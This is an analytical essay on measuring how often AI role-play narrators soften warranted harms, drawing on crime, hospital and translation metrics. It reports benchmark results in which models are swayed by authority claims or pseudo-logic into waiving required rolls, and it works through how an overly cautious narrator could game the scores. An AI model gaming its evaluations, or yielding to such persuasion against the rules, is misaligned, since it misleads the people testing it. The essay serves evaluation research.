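The best evidence of warranted severity is a rule that fixes the outcome. In the courier's game, a roll below 12 means a fatal fall, so the warranted severity is the same whatever the narrator writes next. Some rules leave part of the outcome to a further roll. Suppose a fall kills half the time and bruises half the time. If the narrator never makes that roll, the judge can average the two weights, which gives 13 if death has a weight of 25 and a bruise has a weight of 1.

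Where the rules name no particular harm, the judge needs a standard consequence for each kind of event. Criminologists met a similar problem when they tried to weight crimes by harm. In *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016) measured harm in days of imprisonment. They used the starting point in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, which is the penalty for a first offender before the court considers anything that makes the offence more or less serious. They rejected the maximum sentence because courts rarely impose it, and the sentences courts actually hand down because those also reflect the offender's circumstances.

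Both rejected options would also cause problems in role-play. If a judge assumes the worst conceivable result of every failed roll, it will count each stumble on the stairs as a broken neck that the narrator prevented. If it instead assumes the harm that narrators usually deliver, their leniency becomes part of the standard, and a narrator that softens as much as the others will appear not to soften at all. *TERMJUDGE* (2026), a metric for technical terms in translation, has the same circularity. When its glossary has no entry for a term, it uses the translation system's most frequent choice as the reference, so a model judge first checks that choice against the source text.

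When free-form play has no rules to consult, the judge can use the stakes the narrator stated before the outcome. If the narrator wrote that a fall from this height would kill anyone, a courier who falls from it should die. Statements made afterwards don't count, because a narrator that invents a ledge to save the courier can just as easily add that the drop was never very deep. The judge should also separate the narrator's own statements from the characters' threats, since a bandit who promises to kill the courier may be bluffing. The main weakness of this anchor is that the narrator can improve its score by stating lower stakes from the start.

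A third option is to show independent readers the scene up to the failed roll and ask how bad the consequence should be. They don't know about the rescue, so it can't make the danger look smaller in hindsight. Sui and colleagues cut stories off in a similar way to measure tension, but they had a model guess the ending. Here, the readers should say what the rules and the established facts call for, because anyone who has read adventure stories would guess that the hero survives. If the readers are language models, they may share the narrator's leniency, so people should rate at least a sample of the scenes. This procedure is a proposal, and role-play researchers are not known to have tested it.

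The three anchors work best when rules come first, wherever they settle the matter, followed by stated stakes and then readers for whatever is left. Readers can also check a sample of the moments settled by the other two anchors. If readers regularly expect a milder harm than the rules call for, the narrator may be following the story's tone rather than the rulebook, which is still softening but has a different remedy.

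### Coding one scene

A tester can borrow a severity scale from Blades in the Dark, a tabletop game about a crew of thieves, which grades harm as lesser, moderate, severe or fatal. The game also has a rule that lets players reduce harm, which makes it a good test of the difference between mercy and fair play. According to Fari RPGs' *Blades in the Dark*, a player can always resist a consequence. Resisting usually lowers its severity, for example from fatal to severe, and a roll determines how much stress the character suffers in exchange.

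In an example from Blades in the Dark's *Stress & Trauma*, a character called Cross is stabbed in the chest during a knife fight. The player resists and rolls a 2, so Cross takes 4 stress (6 minus 2), and the harm drops from a punctured lung (level 3) to a chest wound (level 2). The game master has not softened the consequence, because the player accepted stress in exchange for the reduction.

Suppose the courier plays by these rules and a bandit fires a crossbow from two paces. The narrator has established that a failed dodge will be fatal, and the courier fails to dodge.

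| What the narrator describes | Did the player resist and pay stress? | Warranted level | Delivered level | Levels averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bolt kills the courier | No | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The bolt shatters the courier's shoulder | No | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The bolt shatters the courier's shoulder | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The bolt sticks in a tree | No | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The shattered shoulder appears twice, with the same wording but different scores. A judge who reads only the narration could not tell the two apart.

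The rule lets the game master decide whether resisting reduces a consequence or avoids it entirely, so a narrator that always chooses to avoid it may be lenient without breaking any rule. *TERMJUDGE* handles a similar uncertainty by applying the penalty for the mildest error in a family when only the error's family is known. A role-play judge could likewise compare the harm the narrator delivered with the mildest harm the rules allowed, and list the lenient rulings separately.

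Treating the levels as numbers also gives an odd result. Reducing death to a shattered shoulder lowers the severity by one level, and so does sparing the courier a scraped knee, but few players would call those equal. The levels rank harms without showing how far apart they are.

### Turning levels into numbers

The weights of 1, 5 and 25 in the five-narrator example come from translation research, where researchers have assigned numbers to ranked errors for years. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of ten systems, some of them human, for each of two language pairs. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, resampling the data for each weight to see how stable the ranking of the systems was. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking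 with the ability to tell systems apart.

The 5 is therefore a statistical compromise for news translation, not a measurement of how much worse a major error is than a minor one. The 25 has even less to do with fatal harm. Freitag and colleagues used it for passages too garbled to annotate, and dropped the usual "critical" level because they expected annotators to disagree about where that level began. Later schemes, including the one Magdy and colleagues used, give critical errors a weight of 25. A role-play tester can borrow these weights as a familiar convention, but they provide no evidence about how much worse death is than a broken leg.

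The table applies five sets of weights to the same softened harms to show how much the narrators' scores depend on the choice of weights. Narrator E softened nothing, so it scores zero under all five.

| Weights (minor / serious / fatal) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 / 2 / 3 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 / 3 / 4 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 / 5 / 10 | 29 | 40 | 7 | 20 |
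| 1 / 5 / 25 | 44 | 100 | 7 | 50 |

With a weight of 1 for minor harms, B scores higher than A if a death is worth more than a serious harm plus 1⅓ points. Anyone who thinks that death is much worse than a broken leg will therefore rank B as softer, whatever exact weights they choose. The order of A and D depends more on the weights. D scores higher only if a death is worth more than three serious harms plus 4 points, which means a fatal weight above 19 when serious harms are weighted at 5. On the share of severity averted, C leads B at a fatal weight of 25 but falls behind above 35. These thresholds take only a few lines of algebra to find, and they are more informative than a single ranking under one set of weights.

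*TERMJUDGE* reports a larger test of the same kind. Its model judge sorts translation errors into 13 types, with penalties from 1 to 4. The researchers rescored the judge's existing verdicts using every combination of weights from 1 to 4 for six groups of errors, or 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. For each, they measured how well the metric agreed with human scores about which translation system was better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

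Two of the six weights made no measurable difference, including one for an error type that appeared in only 31 of 13,200 cases. Raising the weight for grammatical errors around a term from 1 to 4 lowered average agreement the most, from 0.833 to 0.774. The judge is bad at spotting these errors; in a separate set of geoscience translations, it marked 159 of 219 as correct. A heavy weight on a category that the judge codes poorly mostly adds noise. When the three most troublesome weights stayed at 1, agreement remained between 0.846 and 0.871, and the metric outperformed every competing metric regardless of the other three weights.

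This result is reassuring but limited. The researchers left the weights for the central errors, such as choosing the wrong term, at their defaults. The human scores they used for comparison also depend on the same weights of 1, 5 and 25. The experiment can therefore show that a ranking holds under many changes to the weights, but not that the weights reflect how much an error matters to a reader.

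*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that extracts text and tables from documents, describes its severity levels as "expert judgment, not a measurement". It records each detected error separately from its penalty, so users who disagree with the penalties can change them and recompute the scores. A role-play tester can do the same by publishing the warranted and delivered level of every moment.

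Doulcet and colleagues also cap scores in a way that could reduce the need for large weights. A document's score is either the share of its content that the software recovered or a cap that falls with each serious error, whichever is lower. A page with one badly wrong number therefore can't score high just because the thousand words around it are right. Narrator D's two averted deaths are similarly hidden among 48 delivered scrapes. A rule that no narrator can pass as strict if it averts every death would exclude D without anyone having to decide whether a death counts as much as 25 scrapes or 100.

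### How far judges agree about severity

A weighted score is unreliable if the severity levels are wrong, and judges find those levels hard to assign. The most detailed evidence comes from ERRORQUAKE, Wang's study of factual errors. Each model tested answered 10,000 questions in eight subjects, and two other models scored each answer for severity in steps of half a point. Three human experts also scored 519 of the answers without knowing which model had written them.

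Agreement between single human raters was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and averaging all three raised the reliability to 0.85. Agreement between single model judges was 0.374, and averaging two raised the reliability to 0.545. Some of that gap may come from the samples, because Wang chose the answers for the human raters to cover the whole range of severity, and raters agree more easily when severity varies widely. Even so, one model's opinion of how bad an outcome would have been is a weak basis for a score.

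The model judges also tended to score errors too severely. An expert rechecked 340 answers that they had scored 2.0, a moderate error, and found that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. Correct but heavily qualified answers were among those typically scored too harshly. A role-play judge could similarly overrate the danger in a scene that is described in frightening language but contains little danger, and then wrongly score the narrator as having averted a harm.

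Wang used the slopes of fitted severity curves to separate 85 pairs of models with similar error rates, but the slopes are sensitive to the number of severity levels. Wang had specified in advance that merging the nine levels into fewer should barely change the ranking of models by slope, with a correlation above 0.85. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, although people in a pilot study reliably distinguished only six. The ranking therefore depends partly on distinctions that raters struggle to make.

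The finding that DeepSeek-V3.2 made more severe errors than Ministral-14B is also less clear than it first appears, because the curves in Wang's full results cover different parts of the severity scale. DeepSeek's starts at 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5. When Wang fits Ministral's curve from 0.5 as well, the number of errors falls by a factor of about 3.4 per point instead of 13, which would make Ministral the worse of the two. Ministral doesn't look better in the model judges' raw counts either. DeepSeek and Ministral each gave about 4,260 answers per million with a severity of 3 or more, and Ministral gave more at 2.5 or above (18,291 against 11,028).

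The general claim also holds in a simpler test, in which Wang directly compared the number of answers at 3 or above for every pair with similar error rates and found 58 pairs with a statistically significant difference. A role-play tester should probably also compare softened moments level by level, since a fitted curve adds assumptions that a few dozen rescues can't support. A weighted sum needs no curve, but it can still depend on doubtful distinctions between levels. A quick way to check for this is to merge two neighbouring levels and recompute the scores.

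### A few grave events carry most of the score

Large weights also create a statistical problem, because a single event can dominate the total. Narrator A's eight softenings add up to 44 points, and one averted death supplies 25 of them, more than half. If that death had gone ahead, the score would have been 19, and one more averted death would have made it 69.

Physicists often add up events that carry different weights, and they have a formula for how much evidence such a sum contains. *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications* (2013) treats the number of events as random and gives each one a random weight. That is a reasonable model of softening, because a narrator softens an unpredictable number of harms of varying gravity. The standard error of a plain count of *m* events is about √*m*, so the relative error is 1 ÷ √*m*. For a weighted sum, *Analysis of distorted measurements*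 (2016) estimates the variance by adding up the squared weights, which makes the relative error √Σ*w*² ÷ Σ*w*. Setting the two relative errors equal gives the number of equally weighted events that would be just as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

Here *w* is the severity averted at each softened moment. A averted four minor harms, three serious ones and one death, so the squared weights add up to 4 × 1 + 3 × 25 + 1 × 625 = 704. The effective sample size is 44² ÷ 704 = 2.75, so A's eight softenings carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones would.

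The standard error of A's score is √704, or about 27 points. B's four averted deaths have equal weights, so its effective sample size is 4, but its standard error is 50. B leads A by 100 points to 44, but the standard error of that 56-point gap is about 57, so a tester can't rule out that A and B avert the same amount of harm per 200 turns. These figures are rough because the formula works best with many events, and they leave out disagreement between judges. They also assume that softenings are independent. If a narrator tends to rescue a character repeatedly in some sessions and never in others, the true uncertainty is larger.

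The effective sample size grows in proportion to the number of turns played. At A's mix of harms, a tester would need about 2,200 turns to reach an effective sample size of 30. A flatter scale also increases it. With weights of 1, 3 and 4, the same eight softenings have an effective sample size of 6.1. *TERMJUDGE* uses those three values partly to prevent a few critical errors from dominating a document's score. But under the flatter weights A scores higher than B again, although B has averted four deaths and A only one. If a tester wants deaths to count heavily in the score, it will be noisy until the narrators have had many deaths to narrate.

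Crime statistics have the same property on a much larger scale. Sherman and colleagues cite a study of about 25,000 couples who came to police attention for domestic violence in Suffolk over six years. Fewer than 2% of the couples accounted for 80% of the harm. Sherman and colleagues suggest using their index to distribute police funding, but they recommend averaging it over five years because small changes in the number of serious crimes affect it so much.

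### Two verdicts that changed with the weights

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index multiplies the number of recorded crimes of each type by the number of days in prison that the sentencing guideline gives as the starting point for that crime. A homicide counts for 5,475 days, a rape for 1,825, a robbery for 365, a burglary for 20 and a shoplifting offence for 2. If the starting point is a fine, the index uses the time it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage.

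Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the number of recorded crimes fell by 37%, from about 5.15 million to 3.23 million, but the harm index fell by only 21%. Much of the difference comes from crimes that are common but carry little weight. Thefts from vehicles fell by about 363,000, which was almost a fifth of the drop in the count but removed only 0.7 million days from the index. Recorded rapes rose by about 3,100 over the same period, which added 5.7 million days. Weighting made the measured improvement a little over half as large but did not reverse it.

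The designer of a crime severity scale chooses how much more the gravest crime counts than the mildest. Sherman and colleagues review one earlier scale that gives 14 points to a murder and 1 to a minor misdemeanour, and another, based on a survey of the public, whose top score is more than 300 times its lowest. Their own index counts a homicide 5,475 times as much as a common assault. The ratio of 25 between a fatal and a minor harm in role-play is modest next to the last two, and a tester could defend a figure several times higher.

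Weights did reverse priorities in one measure of hospital safety, PSI-90. It combines the rates of several complications, such as bedsores and blood clots, and the US government's Medicare programme has used it to help decide which hospitals to penalize. In its early versions, each complication's weight depended on how common it was. Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, report that accidental punctures and cuts made up 43.9% of the weight and hip fractures after surgery only 0.18%, although a fracture does far more damage to the patient. A hospital could therefore improve its score most by working on frequent complications, even if they were minor.

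Zrelak and colleagues replaced these weights with ones that combine frequency and harm. They first used Medicare records to estimate how much each complication raised a patient's risk of further harms, such as dialysis, a long stay in a nursing home or death. They then multiplied each added risk by a number from 0, for no loss of quality of life, to 1, for death. They took some of these numbers from published research. To estimate the rest, they had three nurses and eight physicians independently rank all the harms, then fitted a curve that converted average ranks into values, using the harms with published numbers as fixed points. Finally, they lowered several values that seemed too high for harms that pass quickly. Under the new weights, respiratory failure, sepsis and blood clots after surgery became the three largest components and together made up 71% of the total.

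A role-play tester could turn severity levels into numbers in the same way, by having players rank a list of story harms and setting the ends of the scale at "no harm" and "death". The weights would still be a judgment, but they would reflect the players' judgment rather than a convention from translation research.

Dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, point out that equal weights need as much justification as any others. The softening rate also has hidden weights, of the same kind that PSI-90 began with. It is a weighted average of the softening rates for each level of harm, where each level's weight is its share of all the harms due. For narrator D, that is 96% × 0% for scrapes plus 4% × 100% for deaths, so scrapes dominate the rate as accidental punctures dominated PSI-90.

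The choice of weights affected which hospitals Medicare penalized. Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on a measure that includes PSI-90. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) scored one set of data from 1,704 hospitals under the rules for each year from 2015 to 2018. Each year's rules penalized 426 hospitals, but only 169 hospitals were penalized under both the 2016 and 2017 rules. The paper attributes that difference entirely to new PSI-90 weights, which still measured only frequency. The main change was that the agency counted complications among Medicare patients instead of all adults. Harm-based weights arrived with the 2018 rules, which agreed with the 2017 rules on 46% of the penalized hospitals. Part of that change has other causes, because the 2018 rules also added new complications and used a different formula.

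Medicare generally announced its new rules after the period they applied to had ended, so hospitals could not know which complications would count most. A similar problem can arise if people testing narrators choose weights after seeing the scores. Barclay and colleagues warn that different weights "might allow almost any rank to be achieved". It is safer to fix the severity scale and its weights before the first session, and to publish any later reweighting alongside the original result.

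## What counts as an opportunity for softening?

The softening rate is the number of softened moments divided by the number of moments at which harm was due. Finding those moments takes close reading. A program can count words, turns, sessions or failed rolls instead, but dividing by any one of these corrects for one difference between narrators and leaves others in the score.

### What each denominator leaves uncorrected

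Dividing by words works best when everyone scores the same text. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, a model judge gave an official translation 5.80 penalty points per 100 words when given only the text, and 4.57 when also given the pages. The word count was the same both times. But narrators write their own text, and some write far more than others. In *RPGBENCH*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had eight models run text games and suggested staying under 200 words a round. Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp averaged 195 words and DeepSeek V3 averaged 310. If each softened one harm every ten rounds, Gemini would score 0.51 softenings per 1,000 words and DeepSeek only 0.32, even though their players would encounter the same number of softenings per round.

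Dividing by turns removes that problem, but it doesn't correct for how much danger the narrator stages, and one turn can contain several events. Yu and colleagues scored rule-following both by round and by event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked last of the eight models by round, with only 11% of its rounds free of errors, but first by event, with errors in 6% of events. Much of that gap arises because the score by round also includes mistakes in updating the game's variables, such as a character's skills, and Claude made the most of those. But the choice of unit also affects the score. If a narrator gets 6% of events wrong, 94% of its rounds will be free of errors when each has one event, but only 73% when each has five (0.94⁵).

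The share of sessions with at least one softening is even less informative, because it treats a session with one ledge like a session with ten. It also approaches 100% in long sessions for almost every narrator. The strongest model in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without contradicting the story or its rules in 42% of runs. If the risk is the same on every turn, the model fails on about 4% of turns, and 99% of 100-turn sessions would contain at least one failure. A narrator that failed twice as often per turn would score almost the same over 100 turns. Anthropic's testing tool Bloom reports a rate per test conversation, which is therefore comparable only between conversations of similar length.

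Failed rolls come closer to what the tester wants, and a program can read them from the game's log. But some failed rolls, such as a failed search for a book in a library, hurt nobody. Some harms need no roll, as when the courier drinks from a bottle the narrator has already described as poisoned. If the narrator lets the courier cross the chasm without rolling, the log contains no failed roll.

Counting consequential moments excludes harmless failures and includes the poison example. But a fall into a ditch still counts the same as a fall into a ravine, and a narrator can lower its softening rate by staging many minor harms and carrying them out. The count also excludes waived rolls, because no harm is due until the die has landed. A tester should list those separately.

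The event score in *RPGBENCH* is similar to a softening rate. Each event in its games has a condition that decides whether it succeeds, so a program can detect when the narrator announces a success that the character's numbers don't support. But the score combines lenient and harsh errors, and its denominator includes only the events that the model listed for the round. If the model leaves out an ambush that should have happened, the ambush isn't counted.

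### The harms that the narrator delivered

If a tester asks a judge to find rescues and retries, the judge will return a list of softened moments and nothing to divide them by. The judge also has to record every harm that took effect. Suppose the judge finds a share *a* of the softened moments and a share *b* of the delivered ones:

measured rate = *ak* ÷ (*ak* + *b*(*n* − *k*))

When *a* and *b* are equal they cancel out, so a judge who misses a third of everything still gets the right rate on average. When they differ, the measured rate is skewed. Narrator A in the five-narrator table softened 8 harms and delivered 32, a rate of 20%. If the judge finds all 8 softenings but only half of the delivered harms, the measured rate is 8 ÷ 24, or 33%. It rises to 50% if the judge finds a quarter of the delivered harms, and to 100% if the judge finds none. A judge who finds every delivered harm but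 only half of the softenings gets 4 ÷ 36, or 11%.

Uneven misses can also make tied narrators look different. A and B both have a true rate of 20%. If B mentions bruises in passing and the judge overlooks half of B's 16 delivered harms, B's measured rate rises to 33% while A's stays at 20%.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. A judge can easily notice a ledge that appears from nowhere but read past a twisted ankle, because the injury fits the story. But a narrator can also soften a harm by never mentioning it again, which leaves even less to notice. A sensible precaution is to have the judge list every moment at which harm was due before coding what happened at any of them, so that the same standard decides which moments enter the list. A person can then code a sample of transcripts in full and estimate *a* and *b* separately. Where the game tracks health, every lost point should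 also match a harm on the judge's list. No published role-play study appears to have tried these proposals.

### How hospitals define an opportunity

Surgeons have long used a rate with the same structure, called failure to rescue. It is the number of patients who die after a surgical complication divided by the number who have one. Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice*, trace it to a 1992 study of why death rates differed between hospitals with similar complication rates. The hospitals with more deaths were less able to save patients after a complication. Like the softening rate, failure to rescue measures what happens after danger arises separately from how often it arises, although in a hospital everyone wants the rescue.

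Surgeons disagree on what counts as a complication. Varrella and colleagues cite a review that found 131 different complications in the definitions used by 295 studies. They point out that a broader definition gives a lower rate because it includes milder complications that patients usually survive.

The choice of definition changes hospitals' rankings as well as their rates. Wells, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in the definition of ‘failure to rescue’ impacts utility*, applied several definitions to the same 31,199 cancer patients in New Zealand. Of the patients who had at least one of 19 listed complications, 10.4% died within 90 days. Five definitions from the literature gave rates from 10.5% to 18.7%, and each moved between 4 and 11 hospitals into a different quarter of the ranking. Counting only deaths in hospital cut the rate from 10.4% to 5.8% and moved nine hospitals. A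 role-play transcript can similarly miss a harm by ending before it has had time to occur.

The five narrators are just as sensitive to the smallest harm that counts:

| Narrator | All harms | Serious and fatal harms | Fatal harms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| C | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | undefined |
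| D | 2 of 50 (4%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| E | 0 of 5 (0%) | undefined | undefined |

D goes from 4% to 100% when the tester stops counting scrapes. A higher threshold also leaves fewer moments in the denominator, so the tester should set the threshold before reading the transcripts and publish the counts behind each percentage.

Even with an agreed definition, hospitals may record complications differently. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, studied 41,506 Swiss patients with complications, of whom 17.6% died. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best. They found no evidence of biased recording but could not rule it out. They warn that large centres may mainly record severe complications, and that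 smaller hospitals may miss complications, particularly when a patient deteriorates quickly and dies.

Those two habits would push the rate in opposite directions. If a hospital doesn't record mild complications, many survivors drop out of the denominator and the rate rises. If it misses the complication in a patient who dies, that patient drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate falls. A role-play judge makes the same errors when *a* and *b* differ.

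The Swiss figures also show why the mix of dangers matters. About 5% of the patients with blood clots died, against 29% of those with shock or cardiac arrest, so a hospital that treats many patients in shock will have a high rate even if its care is excellent. Schwappach and colleagues adjusted for the type of complication. A simpler correction is to calculate a softening rate for each level of severity and average those rates with the same weights for every narrator. With equal weights, A scores 19% and B scores 33%, which breaks their tie. C and D can't be compared this way, because C staged no fatal harms and D staged no serious ones.

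### A test in which every opportunity is fixed

A tester can fill such gaps by writing the scenes in advance. CoC-Seduce, the benchmark introduced in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, does this for one kind of ruling. Each sample describes a situation, which the model must accept as true, and gives a player's account of what the character does. The model acts as the game master and rules on whether the action needs a dice roll. A roll is needed in 4,608 samples, and the other 768 are routine scenes that don't need one.

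Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) wrote the samples. Each model wrote six risky situations for each of 16 skills in each of four settings, from a 1920s city to ancient China. Experienced players and game masters reviewed every sample, and another game master checked a random tenth of them. The researchers left out social skills such as persuasion because game masters disagree too much about when those skills need a roll.

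Every situation comes with four differently worded versions of the player's statement, and the correct ruling is the same for all four. In one situation, rain has made the roof tiles of a magistrate's compound slippery, and the character wants to jump across a rocky courtyard to a teahouse balcony. The percentages below cover all the samples that required a roll.

| Phrasing | How the player describes the jump | Required rolls waived, average of 22 models | Lowest and highest model |
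|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Takes a running start and tries to jump | 3.63% | 0.09% and 12.41% |
| Authority | Claims to be an imperial scout used to rooftop chases | 9.58% | 0.87% and 25.61% |
| Pseudo-logic | Argues that the physics of wet tiles will double the distance | 17.05% | 3.04% and 43.14% |
| Omission | Announces that the jump succeeds | 6.78% | 1.39% and 16.23% |

Across all four phrasings, the models waived a required roll in 9.26% of cases on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 waived the fewest, at 2.84%, and GPT-5.4 the most, at 21.20%. Newer models were not reliably stricter. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 16.73% for GPT-5 to 21.20% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 8.38% for GPT-5.5.

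The models rarely made the opposite error, asking for a needless roll in about 14 of nearly 17,000 routine cases (0.08%). The researchers conclude that models are biased towards leniency. That is probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair because the routine scenes contain no obstacle or hazard. Scenes that look dangerous but aren't would be a harder test of whether models ask for too many rolls.

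The pseudo-logic result also needs some care because the score records only whether the model called for a roll. Under the instructions, the model should skip the roll if the action is routine and so succeeds, or is impossible and so fails. A model that rejected the player's physics and ruled that the jump fails would therefore count as having waived the roll, even though it had not softened the outcome. This could inflate the figure for pseudo-logic in particular, since its arguments are the most far-fetched.

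CoC-Seduce measures waived checks rather than averted harms. The model never narrates what follows a failed roll, so the test can't detect a model that demands every roll but then softens the failures, for example by having a ledge catch each character who falls. Some waived rolls would also have succeeded anyway. At the courier's odds, 100 waived jumps would avert 55 deaths on average.

The two habits can add up. Let *v* be the share of required rolls that a narrator waives and *s* the share of the resulting harms that it softens completely. If the waived rolls are as dangerous as the others, then on average

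share of the harm that reaches the character = (1 − *v*) × (1 − *s*)

If a narrator waived rolls as often as GPT-5.4 but delivered every harm that came due, its softening rate would be 0%, even though its player would escape about a fifth of the harm that the rules call for.

### What fixed scenes leave out

Every model judged the same scenes, so ranking them by count or by rate gives the same order, but the size of the rate depends on who wrote the scenes. The models failed on 17.00% of the samples that Gemini wrote and 2.11% of those that GPT wrote. Even with neutral phrasing, they waived rolls in 6.71% of Gemini's samples and 0.34% of GPT's, so Gemini's situations must have been harder to judge as well as more persuasively worded. The ranking can also change with the phrasing. Qwen3-235B-Instruct waived the fewest rolls of any model under neutral phrasing but the sixth most under pseudo-logic.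 A rate from fixed scenes compares narrators on those scenes, but it is weak evidence of how often they would waive a roll for an ordinary player.

With fixed scenes, a tester also can't see how a narrator builds danger on its own. A tester who starts the courier at the edge of a chasm won't learn that the narrator would have provided a bridge. But the same scene does test narrator E on a lethal fall, when the worst it had staged on its own was a scrape.

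A short scene also lacks history, and a narrator may treat a character differently after a hundred turns than it would treat a new one. In *RPGBENCH*, the share of GPT-4o's rounds that were free of rule errors fell slightly, from 69.3% in 10-round games to 66.8% in 25-round games. This hints that behaviour drifts, but it is weak evidence about softening because not all of those errors are lenient. Only free play can show how a narrator treats a character over a long story, and in free play the number of due harms varies from session to session.

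### Combining sessions

The pooled rate estimates how likely the narrator is to soften the next harm that comes due, while the average of the session rates describes a typical session. If a narrator softens 1 of 1 due harms in one session and 1 of 9 in another, the pooled rate is 20% and the average is 55.6%.

The same choice arises within a session. Yu and colleagues calculate the share of faulty events in each round and then average over rounds, so a round with one event counts as much as a round with five.

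Averaging session rates is especially misleading when death ends the game. In the earlier example, a lethal harm comes due every ten turns, and a session stops at the first death or after ten such harms. A session has a softening rate of 0% if the character dies at the first harm, 50% at the second, and 67% at the third. If a narrator softens 40% of lethal harms, most characters die at the first one, and the session rates average only 23%. If it softens 80%, they average 61%. With enough sessions, pooling gives the correct rates of 40% and 80%.

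Pooling, however, can let a few large sources dominate the result. In *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, Uramatsu, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that had drawn their complications from administrative records and registries. Of 81,332 patients with complications, 9,353 (11.5%) died, but the median study reported 7.8%, because very large studies with high rates had pulled the pooled figure up. In another group of studies, of serious complications within 30 days, the pooled rate was below the median, at 7.4% compared with 9.6%.

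One very long role-play session could distort a pooled softening rate in the same way, particularly if its player was unusually good at persuading the narrator. The tester can leave out the longest session and see whether the result changes much. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole sessions and recompute the pooled rate each time, because moments from one session share a player and a story. Resampling single moments would treat forty harms from one game as though they came from forty different games, making the rate look more certain than it is.

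## Which scores could an overly cautious narrator game?

An overly cautious narrator can game all four scores. It can do well on them while remaining just as reluctant to let a character come to harm, which is the habit the tester wants to detect. A model can learn a shortcut to a good score when its developers train it on that score. Without that training, it can still game the score by accident if its ordinary caution happens to score well.

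Ordinary caution may be common. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The prompt specified only a nationality and a length, so it put no limit on danger. If a narrator writes a game's events in the same way, the story will call for few severe harms and the narrator will have little to soften.

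### Five moves against four scores

The table shows how five gaming moves affect the scores of the narrators from the five-narrator example. The score before each arrow is without the move, and the score after it is with the move.

| Move | Narrator | Raw count | Severity-weighted score | Softening rate | Share of severity averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage no danger | E, without its five scrapes | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
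| Stage only mild danger and deliver it | E | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Add trivial harms and deliver them all | D, adding 48 scrapes to its two fatal moments | 2 → 2 | 50 → 50 | 100% → 4% | 100% → 51% |
| Leave the stakes unstated | B, in its four fatal scenes | 4 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 20% → 0% | 71.4% → 0% |
| Merge several rescues into one | A, for its three serious softenings | 8 → 6 | 44 → 34 | 20% → 15.8% | 18.3% → 14.8% |

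An overly cautious narrator could best game the scores by staging only mild danger and then delivering the harm, which produces a perfect result on every score. Staging no danger works less well because it leaves the rate and the share undefined. Narrator C stages little danger but softens most of it, so it does well on the raw count (3) and the weighted score (7) but badly on the rate (60%) and the share (77.8%).

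Adding trivial harms lowers only the two scores that have a denominator. The rate is easier to dilute because it counts a scrape as much as a death. D could bring its rate down to 4% by delivering 48 scrapes, but would need 1,200, or six on every turn, to bring its share that low. The share is harder to dilute because a fatal harm is worth 25 points. If it were worth only 4, the same 48 scrapes would bring D's share down to 14%.

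A narrator can leave the stakes unstated, for example by never saying how deep a chasm is. If it writes only that the courier slips and lands on a ledge, the judge cannot tell whether the ledge prevented a death or a bruise. If the judge therefore leaves out B's four fatal scenes, only the 16 harms that B delivered remain, and B looks perfectly strict. If the judge instead recognises the four rescues but codes each unknown harm as minor, B's count and rate stay at 4 and 20%, but its weighted score falls from 100 to 4 and its share to 9%. Vague stakes therefore most distort the scores that depend on severity. This tactic fails when a rule fixes the outcome of the roll, because the judge can then look up what the narrator left out.

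Merging several softenings into one event lowers a narrator's figures only if the judge counts events in the story. Suppose A's player fails three rolls and is due three serious injuries, and a passing healer prevents all of them in one sentence. A judge who counts one softening for each harm due will still record three, but one who logs a single rescue from one serious injury will give A the lower figures in the table.

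### Why no formula can detect avoidance

All four scores come from the same list of consequential moments, each with a warranted severity *w* and a delivered severity *d*. Two narrators with identical lists get identical scores, whatever formula the tester uses.

Suppose two narrators each produce E's list of five delivered scrapes. The first would let the courier die in a ravine, but its player never went near one. The second turns every ravine into a ditch before the player arrives. The tester wants to detect this avoidance, but no choice of weights or denominator can separate the two narrators if the score is computed only from moments they chose to stage.

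The number of turns adds some information, because it shows how much danger the game contained. Let *T* be the number of turns. If the narrator never delivers more harm than was due, then

delivered severity per turn = (*n* ÷ *T*) × (Σ*w* ÷ *n*) × (1 − share of severity averted)

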